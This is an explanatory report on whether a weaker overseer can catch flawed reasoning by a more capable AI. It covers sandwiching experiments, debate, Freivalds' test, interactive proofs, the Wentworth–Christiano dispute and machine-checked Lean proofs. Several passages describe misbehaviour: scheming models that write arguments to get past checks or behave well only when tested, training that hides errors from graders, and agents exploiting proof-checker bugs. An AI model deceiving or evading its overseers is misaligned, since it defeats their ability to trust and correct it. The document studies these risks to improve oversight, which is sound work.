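# Can a weaker overseer detect flawed reasoning by a more capable system?

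## The question and the terms needed to follow it

People often have to accept or reject reasoning that they could not have produced. Patients take advice from surgeons, juries weigh the testimony of forensic chemists, and ministers approve forecasts made by economists. An *overseer* is a person or AI system that must decide whether to accept another's reasoning. The problem matters for AI because developers train models partly by judging their output, which gets harder as the models become more capable than the people and programs judging them. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer weaker than the system it judges can still tell good reasoning from bad, and about what help it would need.

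*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the typical case. Someone asks an AI system a very difficult question and receives a big report on public policy or a scientific experiment. They do not understand the science, so they cannot tell whether the report is correct or how to improve it.

Suppose a health ministry official asks a model whether subsidies for heat pumps would reduce winter deaths. The model returns a forty-page report concluding that they would prevent about 300 a year. On page 23, it compares households that bought heat pumps with households that did not, and attributes the whole difference in mortality to the heating. But the buyers were also richer, which could explain part of the difference. A statistician would probably notice this flaw, but the official, who last studied statistics at school, does not, and has until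 Friday to accept the report or send it back.

The official is the overseer. In an experiment, an overseer who gives a verdict on an answer or argument is called a *judge*. The *capability gap* is how much better the overseen system is than the overseer at a given task. Here the task is statistical reasoning about health, and the official may still have far more information than the model about what the ministry can afford.

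*Flawed reasoning* means an argument with a false premise or an invalid step, whether or not its conclusion is true. The argument on page 23 would still be flawed even if heat pumps did save 300 lives a year. The definition applies to the argument as written, which may differ from how the model reached its answer. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a model sometimes guesses an answer, then writes a convincing rationalisation when asked why it is true. He thinks people do the same. Reading the forty pages therefore tests the case for the conclusion, but may reveal little about how the model got there.

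The official could check the report in two ways. An *outcome check* tests only the conclusion. For example, the ministry could subsidise heat pumps in a random half of its districts and count the deaths. A *process check* examines the steps that led to the conclusion, including page 23. The trial's results could also serve as *ground truth*, an independently established answer that verdicts can be scored against.

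The two checks can disagree. An outcome check passes a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer, and the ministry may then apply the same bad method to insulation grants. It can also fail a good argument, since careful inference from evidence sometimes leads to a false conclusion. A process check avoids both problems, but only if the overseer can follow the steps, which the capability gap makes uncertain.

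### Where the flaws come from

How hard a flaw is to catch depends on how it got into the argument. The simplest case is honest error, where the model misreads a table or fails to account for heat-pump buyers being richer. Such errors occur where the task is hard for the model, regardless of who will read the result, so some will fall in areas where the overseer is competent.

Training can also preserve errors because they look right. In a common training method, a person or another model grades the outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards outputs that get high grades. A mistake that the grader cannot see does not lower the grade. If the mistake also makes the argument more persuasive, it raises the grade, and training makes such mistakes more frequent, even if the model has no intention to mislead.

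Irving illustrated the mechanism to 80,000 Hours with the board game Go. A Go model trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength will soon learn moves that work only against that opponent, and a strong player will then beat it badly. Irving, once a decent amateur, noticed the same decline in his own play after too many games against much weaker players. A weak overseer in training is like the weak opponent. The longer the training, the more the remaining errors are concentrated in what the overseer does not check.

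The last source is deliberate deception, which AI researchers call scheming: a model has an aim its overseer would object to and writes its argument to get past the overseer's check. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh proposes evaluating oversight methods separately with and without scheming. If the models are not scheming, experimenters can withhold the correct answers, let the overseers try any approach, and score the result. If the models might be scheming, one team prepares copies of the model that try to undermine the method, and the team that designed the method has to show that it still works.

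The rest of this report mainly covers honest errors and errors that training has preserved. Deception raises further questions about a model's aims, and a scheming model can adapt to the check, for instance by behaving well whenever it detects a test.

### Detection rate and false alarm rate

An overseer who flags every argument will catch every flaw, so a count of caught flaws means little on its own. Measuring an overseer's performance requires both the *detection rate*, which is the share of flawed arguments the overseer flags, and the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of sound arguments the overseer flags.

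If a judge with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% reviews 1,000 arguments, of which 50 are flawed, the judge catches 40 of the flawed arguments and also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound arguments | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 arguments that the judge flags, 40 are flawed, or about 30%. Most of the alarms are false even though the judge is fairly good, because sound arguments are much more common than flawed ones. Of the 865 arguments that the judge accepts, 10 are flawed, or about 1.2%, compared with 5% of all the arguments before judging. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm could follow from acting on a flawed argument, and on who has to deal with the 95 sound arguments that were wrongly flagged.

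Overall accuracy would not show most of this. The judge gives the right verdict 895 times out of 1,000, or 89.5%, while a judge who accepted everything without reading it would score 95%.

In general, if *p* is the share of arguments that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

- the share of flagged arguments that are flawed is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*);
- the share of accepted arguments that are flawed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

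Both depend on *p*, which an overseer outside the laboratory rarely knows. If the same judge reviews 1,000 arguments of which 500 are flawed, 400 of its 450 flags are now correct, but 100 of the 550 arguments it accepts are flawed, or 18%.

The judge's detection rate can also change, because it depends on which kinds of flaws the model produces. Suppose that a developer trains the model against this judge until most of the 50 remaining flaws are of kinds that the judge misses, and the detection rate falls to 20%. The judge now accepts 895 arguments, of which 40 (4.5%) are flawed, hardly better than with no judge. A detection rate measured on honest errors may therefore be a poor guide to how often an overseer catches errors that have survived training against it.

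### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable as AI systems surpass their supervisors. Many proposals use AI systems to help the overseer. For example, a critic looks for faults in another system's answer, and in debate two systems argue before a weaker judge. Ansh describes the aim as making the assisted overseer stronger than the system it oversees, and keeping it stronger as that system improves. An alternative, weak-to-strong generalisation, leaves the overseer weak and tries to get the stronger model to learn the right lesson from imperfect grades. Ansh would combine the two.

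Such methods are hard to test because they are meant for tasks on which nobody can check the answers, and without checked answers nobody can tell whether a method worked. *Sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using a task on which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts or anything they have written, and the experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training would try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book.

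Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a first, simplified version at the AI company Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). Participants could talk to an unreliable AI assistant but could not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. With the assistant's help, participants beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

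The experiment was small, with five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for doing better unaided than the model did. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84%, compared with 57% for the others. The exclusion makes sense because the experiment requires participants who are less capable than the model, but it leaves four people per task. The assistant was also a 2022 model, far weaker than current ones.

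Another limit is that the answer key checks only the final answer. A participant may have chosen the right option after accepting a bad argument, so the scores give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for arguments. Also, nobody had trained the assistant to persuade these particular participants.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and a model builds it. The supervised model writes a requirements document, and the researchers measure how close a non-expert's supervision comes to an expert's. They judge the document rather than the finished program because reviewing a large codebase takes a lot of expertise and bugs would obscure whether the model had understood what the user wanted.

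Sandwiching works only where ground truth exists, but the worrying cases lack it. Ansh's partial answer is to choose a test subject about as hard as the one that matters. Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as AI safety research, and that people are better at evaluating such protocols mainly because they have worked on them for longer. Ansh concedes that a scheming model could probably tell the two subjects apart.

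### What researchers disagree about

The most hopeful view is that existing tools are enough. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and an overseer can reject an argument after one failed test, without following all of it. Laboratories, journals and courts have long relied on people who know more than those who check their work. AI companies' plans partly reflect this view, at least as Irving described them to 80,000 Hours. The companies would train the model to have a good character, have models help supervise themselves, and monitor them closely. Irving thinks this could work but sees no strong argument that it will.

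Irving, a critic of these plans, attributes some of the companies' optimism to a belief that good behaviour carries over to new situations, and recalls arguing about it with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, in 2018 or 2019. Around 2022, Irving's team at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that mostly avoided racist answers to factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they may, but would not rely on it.

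A second view is that a weak overseer can succeed only with help from AI systems, under rules that make honesty the winning strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) argues that debate could give a model the right training signal if it were combined with good human input, guarantees that training explores enough of the model's possible behaviour, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw no participant can locate. Irving, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that no good solution to that last problem exists yet.

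The third view is that the checker must be about as capable as the system it checks. An overseer can flag only the flaws it can recognise, and training against that overseer leaves the others in place. AI helpers do not remove the difficulty, because the overseer must then decide which helper to believe. A checker as capable as the system would recognise more flaws, but it would need checking too. Irving, who does not hold this view, illustrates the difficulty by imagining a perfect superintelligent model that travels back in time to supervise its own training. That would go well, but developers have to supervise the training before such a model exists.

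In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his pessimism about AI, at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. They began by taking turns stating a belief while the other showed how strongly he disagreed by the height of his hand. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that superalignment, the task of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people want, is more or less beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

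Yudkowsky's statement covers more than checking. It fits well with the third view but does not entail it, since someone could think the whole task hopeless and still expect weak overseers to catch many errors. Irving raised a hand but still had doubts about present methods, telling 80,000 Hours that "none of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale" and that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed.

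Some positions don't fit neatly into any of the three views because they depend on how large the capability gap is or what kind of ability the checker needs. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

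*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes building a specialist AI system to oversee one particular model. Developers would train the specialist on a large body of experiments on that model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers, until it could detect, for example, whether the model's written reasoning was a rationalisation of an answer already settled. The specialist might match the model at this job while remaining weaker at most others. People would still need grounds for trusting its answers, and Steinhardt makes that a design requirement.

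## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

The main reason to expect a weak overseer to catch a more capable system's mistakes is that checking an answer often takes less time and skill than finding it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving the puzzle takes a long time but anyone can check a completed grid. Jan Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, adds the example of competitive sport, where spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in. If they couldn't tell, nobody would know which athletes were good.

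To get from such examples to the oversight of AI, one has to accept four claims:

1. For the task in question, some check costs much less than producing the answer.
2. The overseer can carry out that check correctly, and it tests what the overseer cares about.
3. The check still catches wrong answers when the system has searched for answers that pass it.
4. The overseer can do without the sound answers that the check fails to confirm.

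All four hold for some mathematical tasks. For a forty-page report on heat pumps, each is doubtful.

### The class NP

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

Computer scientists describe such cases with the class *NP*, the set of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and a million?" is in NP because the factor itself is a certificate. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program *V* such that the answer for input *x* is yes if and only if *V* accepts *x* together with some certificate *w*. The length of *w* and the running time of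 *V* may grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square or cube.

The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can answer within such a time limit without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would make them easy to check but hard to solve, but nobody has proved it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that checking is easy in general, yet in a comment on Wentworth (2024), *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he put the chance that P and NP are equal at only 10–15%.

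He objects that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Even if P and NP differ, that shows only that checking is easier than solving for some of these problems, not how many of the tasks people want to delegate are easier to check than to do.

The definition of NP also requires short, checkable evidence only for yes answers. "Does this report contain a flaw?" resembles an NP problem, because one sentence pointing out that the heat-pump buyers were richer is good evidence for a yes. There may be no comparably short evidence that a report has no flaws. An overseer who receives a specific objection therefore has an easier job than one who has to certify the whole report.

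### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check that satisfies the first three claims. Someone supplies three grids of numbers (matrices) *A*, *B* and *C*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, and says that *AB* = *C*. The schoolbook way to check this is to compute *AB*, which takes *n*³ multiplications, or a billion for *n* = 1,000.

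Freivalds' test checks whether *AB* equals *C* without computing *AB*. The checker picks a column *r* of *n* random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Each of the three products requires *n*² multiplications, so one trial takes about 3 million multiplications, counting the trivial ones by 0 and 1.

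Take a small case. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the supplied *C* has 13 in place of the 12. There are four possible choices of *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | fails |
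| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | fails |

Half the choices of *r* expose the error, and no wrong *C* has a better chance of passing the test. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. With every other entry of *r* fixed, changing the *k*th from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of *Dr* by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two values can make that entry of *Dr* zero. The test passes only if all of *Dr* is zero, so a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/2.

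With fresh random choices each time, a wrong *C* passes all 20 trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the arithmetic is exact, a correct *C* always passes, so there are no false alarms. The 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications. Strassen's algorithm, the most widely known of the faster methods for multiplying matrices, would still need a little under 300 million to compute the product.

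The bound holds no matter how clever the supplier of *C* is, as long as *C* is fixed before the checker draws *r*. A supplier who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put any errors in the second column without being detected. The test also doesn't check whether *A* and *B* were the right matrices to multiply. If they came from a faulty model of winter deaths, even a correct product would reflect that model's faults.

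### Questioning a stronger prover

Freivalds' checker needs only the finished answer, but other claims become checkable when the checker can ask questions. Suppose a wine taster says that two wines differ, and an official who can't taste any difference must decide whether that is true. For each of 20 unmarked glasses, the official secretly tosses a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the taster which it is. If the wines are identical, the taster can only guess and has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right. If they differ, a good taster gets all 20 right. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence that the wines differ, even though the official still can't taste the difference.

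Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalised this kind of exchange in 1985 as an *interactive proof*. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has limited time and can toss coins. The protocol must have *completeness*, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. It must also have *soundness*, which means that no prover, even a cheating one, can convince the verifier of a false statement except with small probability.

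A procedure called the sum-check protocol illustrates how much the verifier can gain. Let *g* be a polynomial in 50 variables that is quick to evaluate at any single point. The prover asserts that *g*, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1, gives the total *K*. There are 2⁵⁰ such settings, about a quadrillion, so the verifier cannot do the sum. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The exchange goes as follows:

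1. The verifier asks for the sum with the first variable left open. An honest prover replies with a polynomial *h* in that one variable.
2. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = *K*, and rejects if it does not.
3. The verifier picks a random number *s* and substitutes it for the first variable. The prover must now show that the remaining sum, over 49 variables, equals *h*(*s*).
4. They repeat this until every variable has a value. The verifier then evaluates *g* once and compares.

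If *K* is wrong, the true *h* would fail the check in step 2, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than 3 points, so they almost certainly differ at a random *s*. The prover then has to defend another false total with one fewer variable. When no variables remain, the verifier can see the discrepancy directly. With a prime near a trillion, the prover avoids detection with probability below one in a billion.

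Adi Shamir extended this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. *IP* is the class of problems with interactive proofs. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, much harder problems, such as working out who wins certain board games played on very large boards. A prover could therefore convince a verifier with little time that a position is winning, without the verifier exploring the possible games. However, the theorem assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

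The results depend on assumptions that ordinary arguments rarely meet. One is that the claim is precise. "Subsidies would prevent about 300 deaths a year" leaves open which years are meant and what would have happened without the subsidies, so a model could switch between different claims when questioned. Another is that the verifier follows a fixed protocol. In conversation, the model's answers influence what the official asks next, and may steer the questions away from page 23.

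Random questions are no easier to transfer to ordinary prose. They work in the sum-check protocol because a lie in one place forces further lies almost everywhere. Probabilistically checkable proofs use the same idea. They are written in a special format that spreads any error widely, so a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. In ordinary prose, an error can stay in one place. An official who reads one random page of a forty-page report has a 1 in 40 chance of picking page 23, where the flaw is, and would probably not recognise it.

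### A person questioning a language model

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc worked out the conditions that must hold for a person questioning a language model to get comparable guarantees. Their prover may be arbitrarily capable, and their verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes and has a limited number of rounds.

The person chooses *δ*, the highest probability of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate, and starts with an evidence value of 1. In each round, they check the claim and, if it passes, divide the evidence value by the highest probability that a false claim would pass. They accept the claim once the value reaches 1/*δ*, and reject it if a check fails or the rounds run out first. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the person performs it correctly with probability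 at least *c*, they divide by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

With Freivalds' test, for example, *q* is 1/2. If *c* is 0.99, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.98. For *δ* = 5%, the evidence has to reach 20, which takes five passes.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a false claim gets through with probability at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. The conditions are demanding:

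- The claim must be definitely true or false and stay the same throughout. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- Each check that counts as evidence must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
- The person must perform each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even when the model presents its replies in a way that makes mistakes more likely.
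- For true claims to be accepted, the model must also give adequate answers with a known minimum probability, and there must be enough rounds to reach the threshold.

Questions that only ask for clarification do not count as evidence. The person may still follow up on suspicions, as long as each round includes a random check with a probability set in advance.

In a worked example with matrices of 20 rows, the tolerable error is 5% for false claims and 10% for true ones. Five rounds of Freivalds' test meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% on accepting a false claim and 8.9% on rejecting a true one. Four rounds accept too many false claims, and six reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly misses the target for false claims, at 6.2%, because the person is more likely to slip during the longer calculation. But the mental difficulty of each procedure is an assumption, and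 halving it for direct multiplication lets that method meet both targets too.

The result is useful mainly because it identifies what someone would have to measure before trusting a review of this kind. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in people. The second condition is the hardest to satisfy for the heat-pump report, because nobody can list everything that must be true of a good policy argument and draw from that list at random.

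### Programs that halt

In 2022 Wentworth offered a counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually halts, since one line is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches the consequences of the standard axioms of arithmetic for a contradiction, can ask for another. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that it's hard to measure, the customer can ask for a taller one.

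Other participants suggested requiring the producer to supply a proof that the program halts, which a proof assistant could check. One pointed out that checking can never be harder than producing if the checker may use any method, because the checker could run the producer's procedure and see whether it finds a solution. That is correct, but it doesn't help an overseer who lacks the producer's abilities.

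I think Christiano's reply succeeds against the counterexample as stated.

However, a checker that always reaches a verdict and never wrongly accepts a program must reject infinitely many programs that do halt. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add those as a list of exceptions and obtain a procedure that decides whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. For example, the rule "accept only programs with no loops and no recursion" never accepts a program that runs forever, but it excludes almost all useful software.

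### What rejection costs

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model proposes a conference schedule of ten sessions, with the claim that it has no conflicts. A full check covers 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. Each round, an organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it correctly 90% of the time. Since a bad schedule may violate only one of the 100, each pass is weak evidence, and the organiser needs 332 passes to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds will so reject every schedule, including perfect ones. An organiser who made no mistakes could settle the matter by checking all 100 requirements once.

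The same paper reports simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another, usually weaker, questioned it. The test questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science problems, and from 513 multiple-choice items in Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects. The table counts a first answer as accepted only if it survived unchanged, so the last column includes right answers that the defending model abandoned under questioning.

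| Answering model / questioning model | Test | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (38%) | 81 of 190 (43%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) |
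| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) |

On GPQA, the GPT pair accepted few wrong answers, but only a little over half of the right ones. On the harder test, Haiku was slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one. Of the 158 answers it accepted, 85% were wrong, compared with 81% of all first answers, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA, Haiku accepted 6% of them, and 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. The questioning models ran no checks with known error rates, so none of these results tests the theorem. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table.

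Leike has argued that rejecting sound work matters less than accepting flawed work, because developers can use more computing power to generate more candidates. This is right if the overseer rejects mainly flawed work. Suppose half of all candidates are flawed and the overseer detects 90% of the flawed ones. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, one in ten accepted candidates is flawed. If it wrongly rejects 90% of the sound ones, half of the accepted candidates are flawed, the same share as if it had picked at random. Generating more candidates does not change either share.

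### How general is the advantage?

Wentworth and Christiano have argued for years about whether checking an answer is easier than finding it, and they disagree less about NP than about ordinary life. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems may well deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, but he thinks that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A physicist can verify that general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented the theory, and an engineer who can run experiments on a new computer chip can tell whether it is good without knowing how to build one.

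Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion from the products in his house. He thinks that if he researched his keyboard, desk or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when buying because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects that people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems without knowing what to look for will likewise get work with flaws they fail to notice.

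A commenter who shares Christiano's view objected that hidden faults in a refrigerator show that checking is hard, whereas the original claim is that checking is easier than producing. Wentworth would find it even harder to build a better refrigerator. Similarly, in Leike's smartphone example, choosing the phone you prefer is easier than making one.

The objection is fair, but the weaker claim it defends is not enough for oversight. A check can be much easier than building a refrigerator and still be too hard for the overseer. Wei notes that it takes years to build a website like Instagram but little time to check whether it works. But when a contractor sends Wentworth a large piece of code, he also wants to know that it has no security holes, and he can't learn that by trying out the program. Tools exist for proving such properties, but he finds that stating exactly what he wants is often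 as much work as writing the code.

Christiano answers the security problem by arguing that an overseer need not find the hole unaided. Attackers can hide a fault in one place while defenders must search everywhere, but once someone points to the fault, it is usually easy to confirm. He had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. He asked for examples of security holes that stay hard to recognise even after someone points them out.

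Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so their absence proves little. He added that juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that ordinary people often can't follow a valid objection when a lawyer makes one. Another participant thought juries might go wrong for other reasons. Christiano suggested settling the matter in cases where ground truth is available. Someone who says a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, and researchers could then measure whether other people take one hour, ten or a hundred to accept the explanation. That seems the better way to make progress, because it tests human judgement by measurement instead of debating it in general terms.

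They also differ over how much an overseer must catch. Wentworth argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing an error carried the death penalty, he said, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that hardly anyone would dare to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That may be enough when errors do limited damage and can be corrected later, but it is much less reassuring when one accepted error could be catastrophic.

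### Searching for convincing answers

The strongest objection to the argument is to its third claim, that a check keeps working when the system searches for answers that pass. Leike's 2022 post *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed using AI systems to do alignment research. Wentworth objected in the comments that searching for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

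He supported the objection with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good proposals for making AI safe, only a tiny fraction will actually be good, because being good is a further complicated requirement. Another commenter gave illustrative numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a proposal picked at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Selecting more strictly for a promising appearance cannot solve this problem, so the evidence that a proposal works has to come from something other than its appearance.

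Christiano pointed out that the same count applies to proposals written by people, who sometimes write good ones. He thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but that good work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the review is long and the critics are well informed. Wentworth answered that human authors can observe their own thinking, which gives them grounds for trusting the process as well as the product. It might be easier for an AI system to invent a plausible line of thought than to follow one.

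The counting argument is weaker than it appears because people and trained models don't pick at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. But training a model against a reviewer can still lower the reviewer's detection rate, as in the earlier example of the judge. Freivalds' test avoids this problem because its bound covers every possible wrong answer, while a human reviewer's detection rate has no such bound.

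Christiano thought the outcome depended on how good the reviewers are, and that an argument giving the same answer for all imperfect reviewers must be wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was where they differed. Leike took a position between them. He thought it unlikely but possible that unaided people could reject every bad proposal from the first AI systems capable of useful alignment research. He was more hopeful about people assisted by AI.

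Both sides accept that the advantage varies by subject and that checking is easiest in mathematics. Wentworth thinks checking is easy where researchers have already found precise definitions of what they are studying, but that finding those definitions is most of the work. A commenter in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The commenter roughly guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. Christiano nevertheless thinks that recognising a good cipher, or a good definition, is easier than inventing one.

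## Proofs checked by machine

Mathematicians can check a proof with a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and this works however large the capability gap is. The one most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. *Formalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language, used to be very slow. As Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

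### How Lean checks a proof

In an example from de Moura's slides, *Lean*, the user defines a number *n* as odd if some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies *k* = 1, and Lean confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the user supplies *k* = 2, the result is 5 and Lean rejects the proof.

Longer proofs work in the same way. The user enters definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. One rule is that "A" and "if A then B" give "B". Users usually let automated tools or an AI model fill in steps, and nobody has to trust these tools because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

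Proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Lean lets users put a placeholder where a proof is missing, but it can also list every axiom on which a theorem depends, which shows whether the placeholder was used. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder.

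### Why the checker can be weak

The kernel could not have found any of these proofs, but it only has to check whether each step fits a rule, which is no harder when the author is a superhuman mathematician. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as scalable oversight, points out that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long and intricate for most people to audit, but the theorem's statement is short. An overseer can read the statement and leave the proof to the kernel.

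On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean, written with Claude, and a four-page note that did not contain the proof. Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib had certified the statement and the proof. Nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers.

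Checking a proof by machine needs computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory while trying to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, in Lean and in other proof assistants. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that Lean accepted several invalid proofs, including a widely publicised "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and that an independent checker missed the errors too. Using several separately written checkers reduces this risk but does not remove it. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how he built a checker that comes with its own correctness proof. The community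 then used it on the Riemann proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

When a proof is written in ordinary language, translating it for a machine checker adds false alarms. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates such proofs into Lean and reports an expert review of 137 proofs from its user studies. The system rarely passed a flawed or incomplete proof, but it marked 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs (27%) as wrong or incomplete. A rejection may therefore mean only that the translation failed.

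### What AI systems proved in 2026

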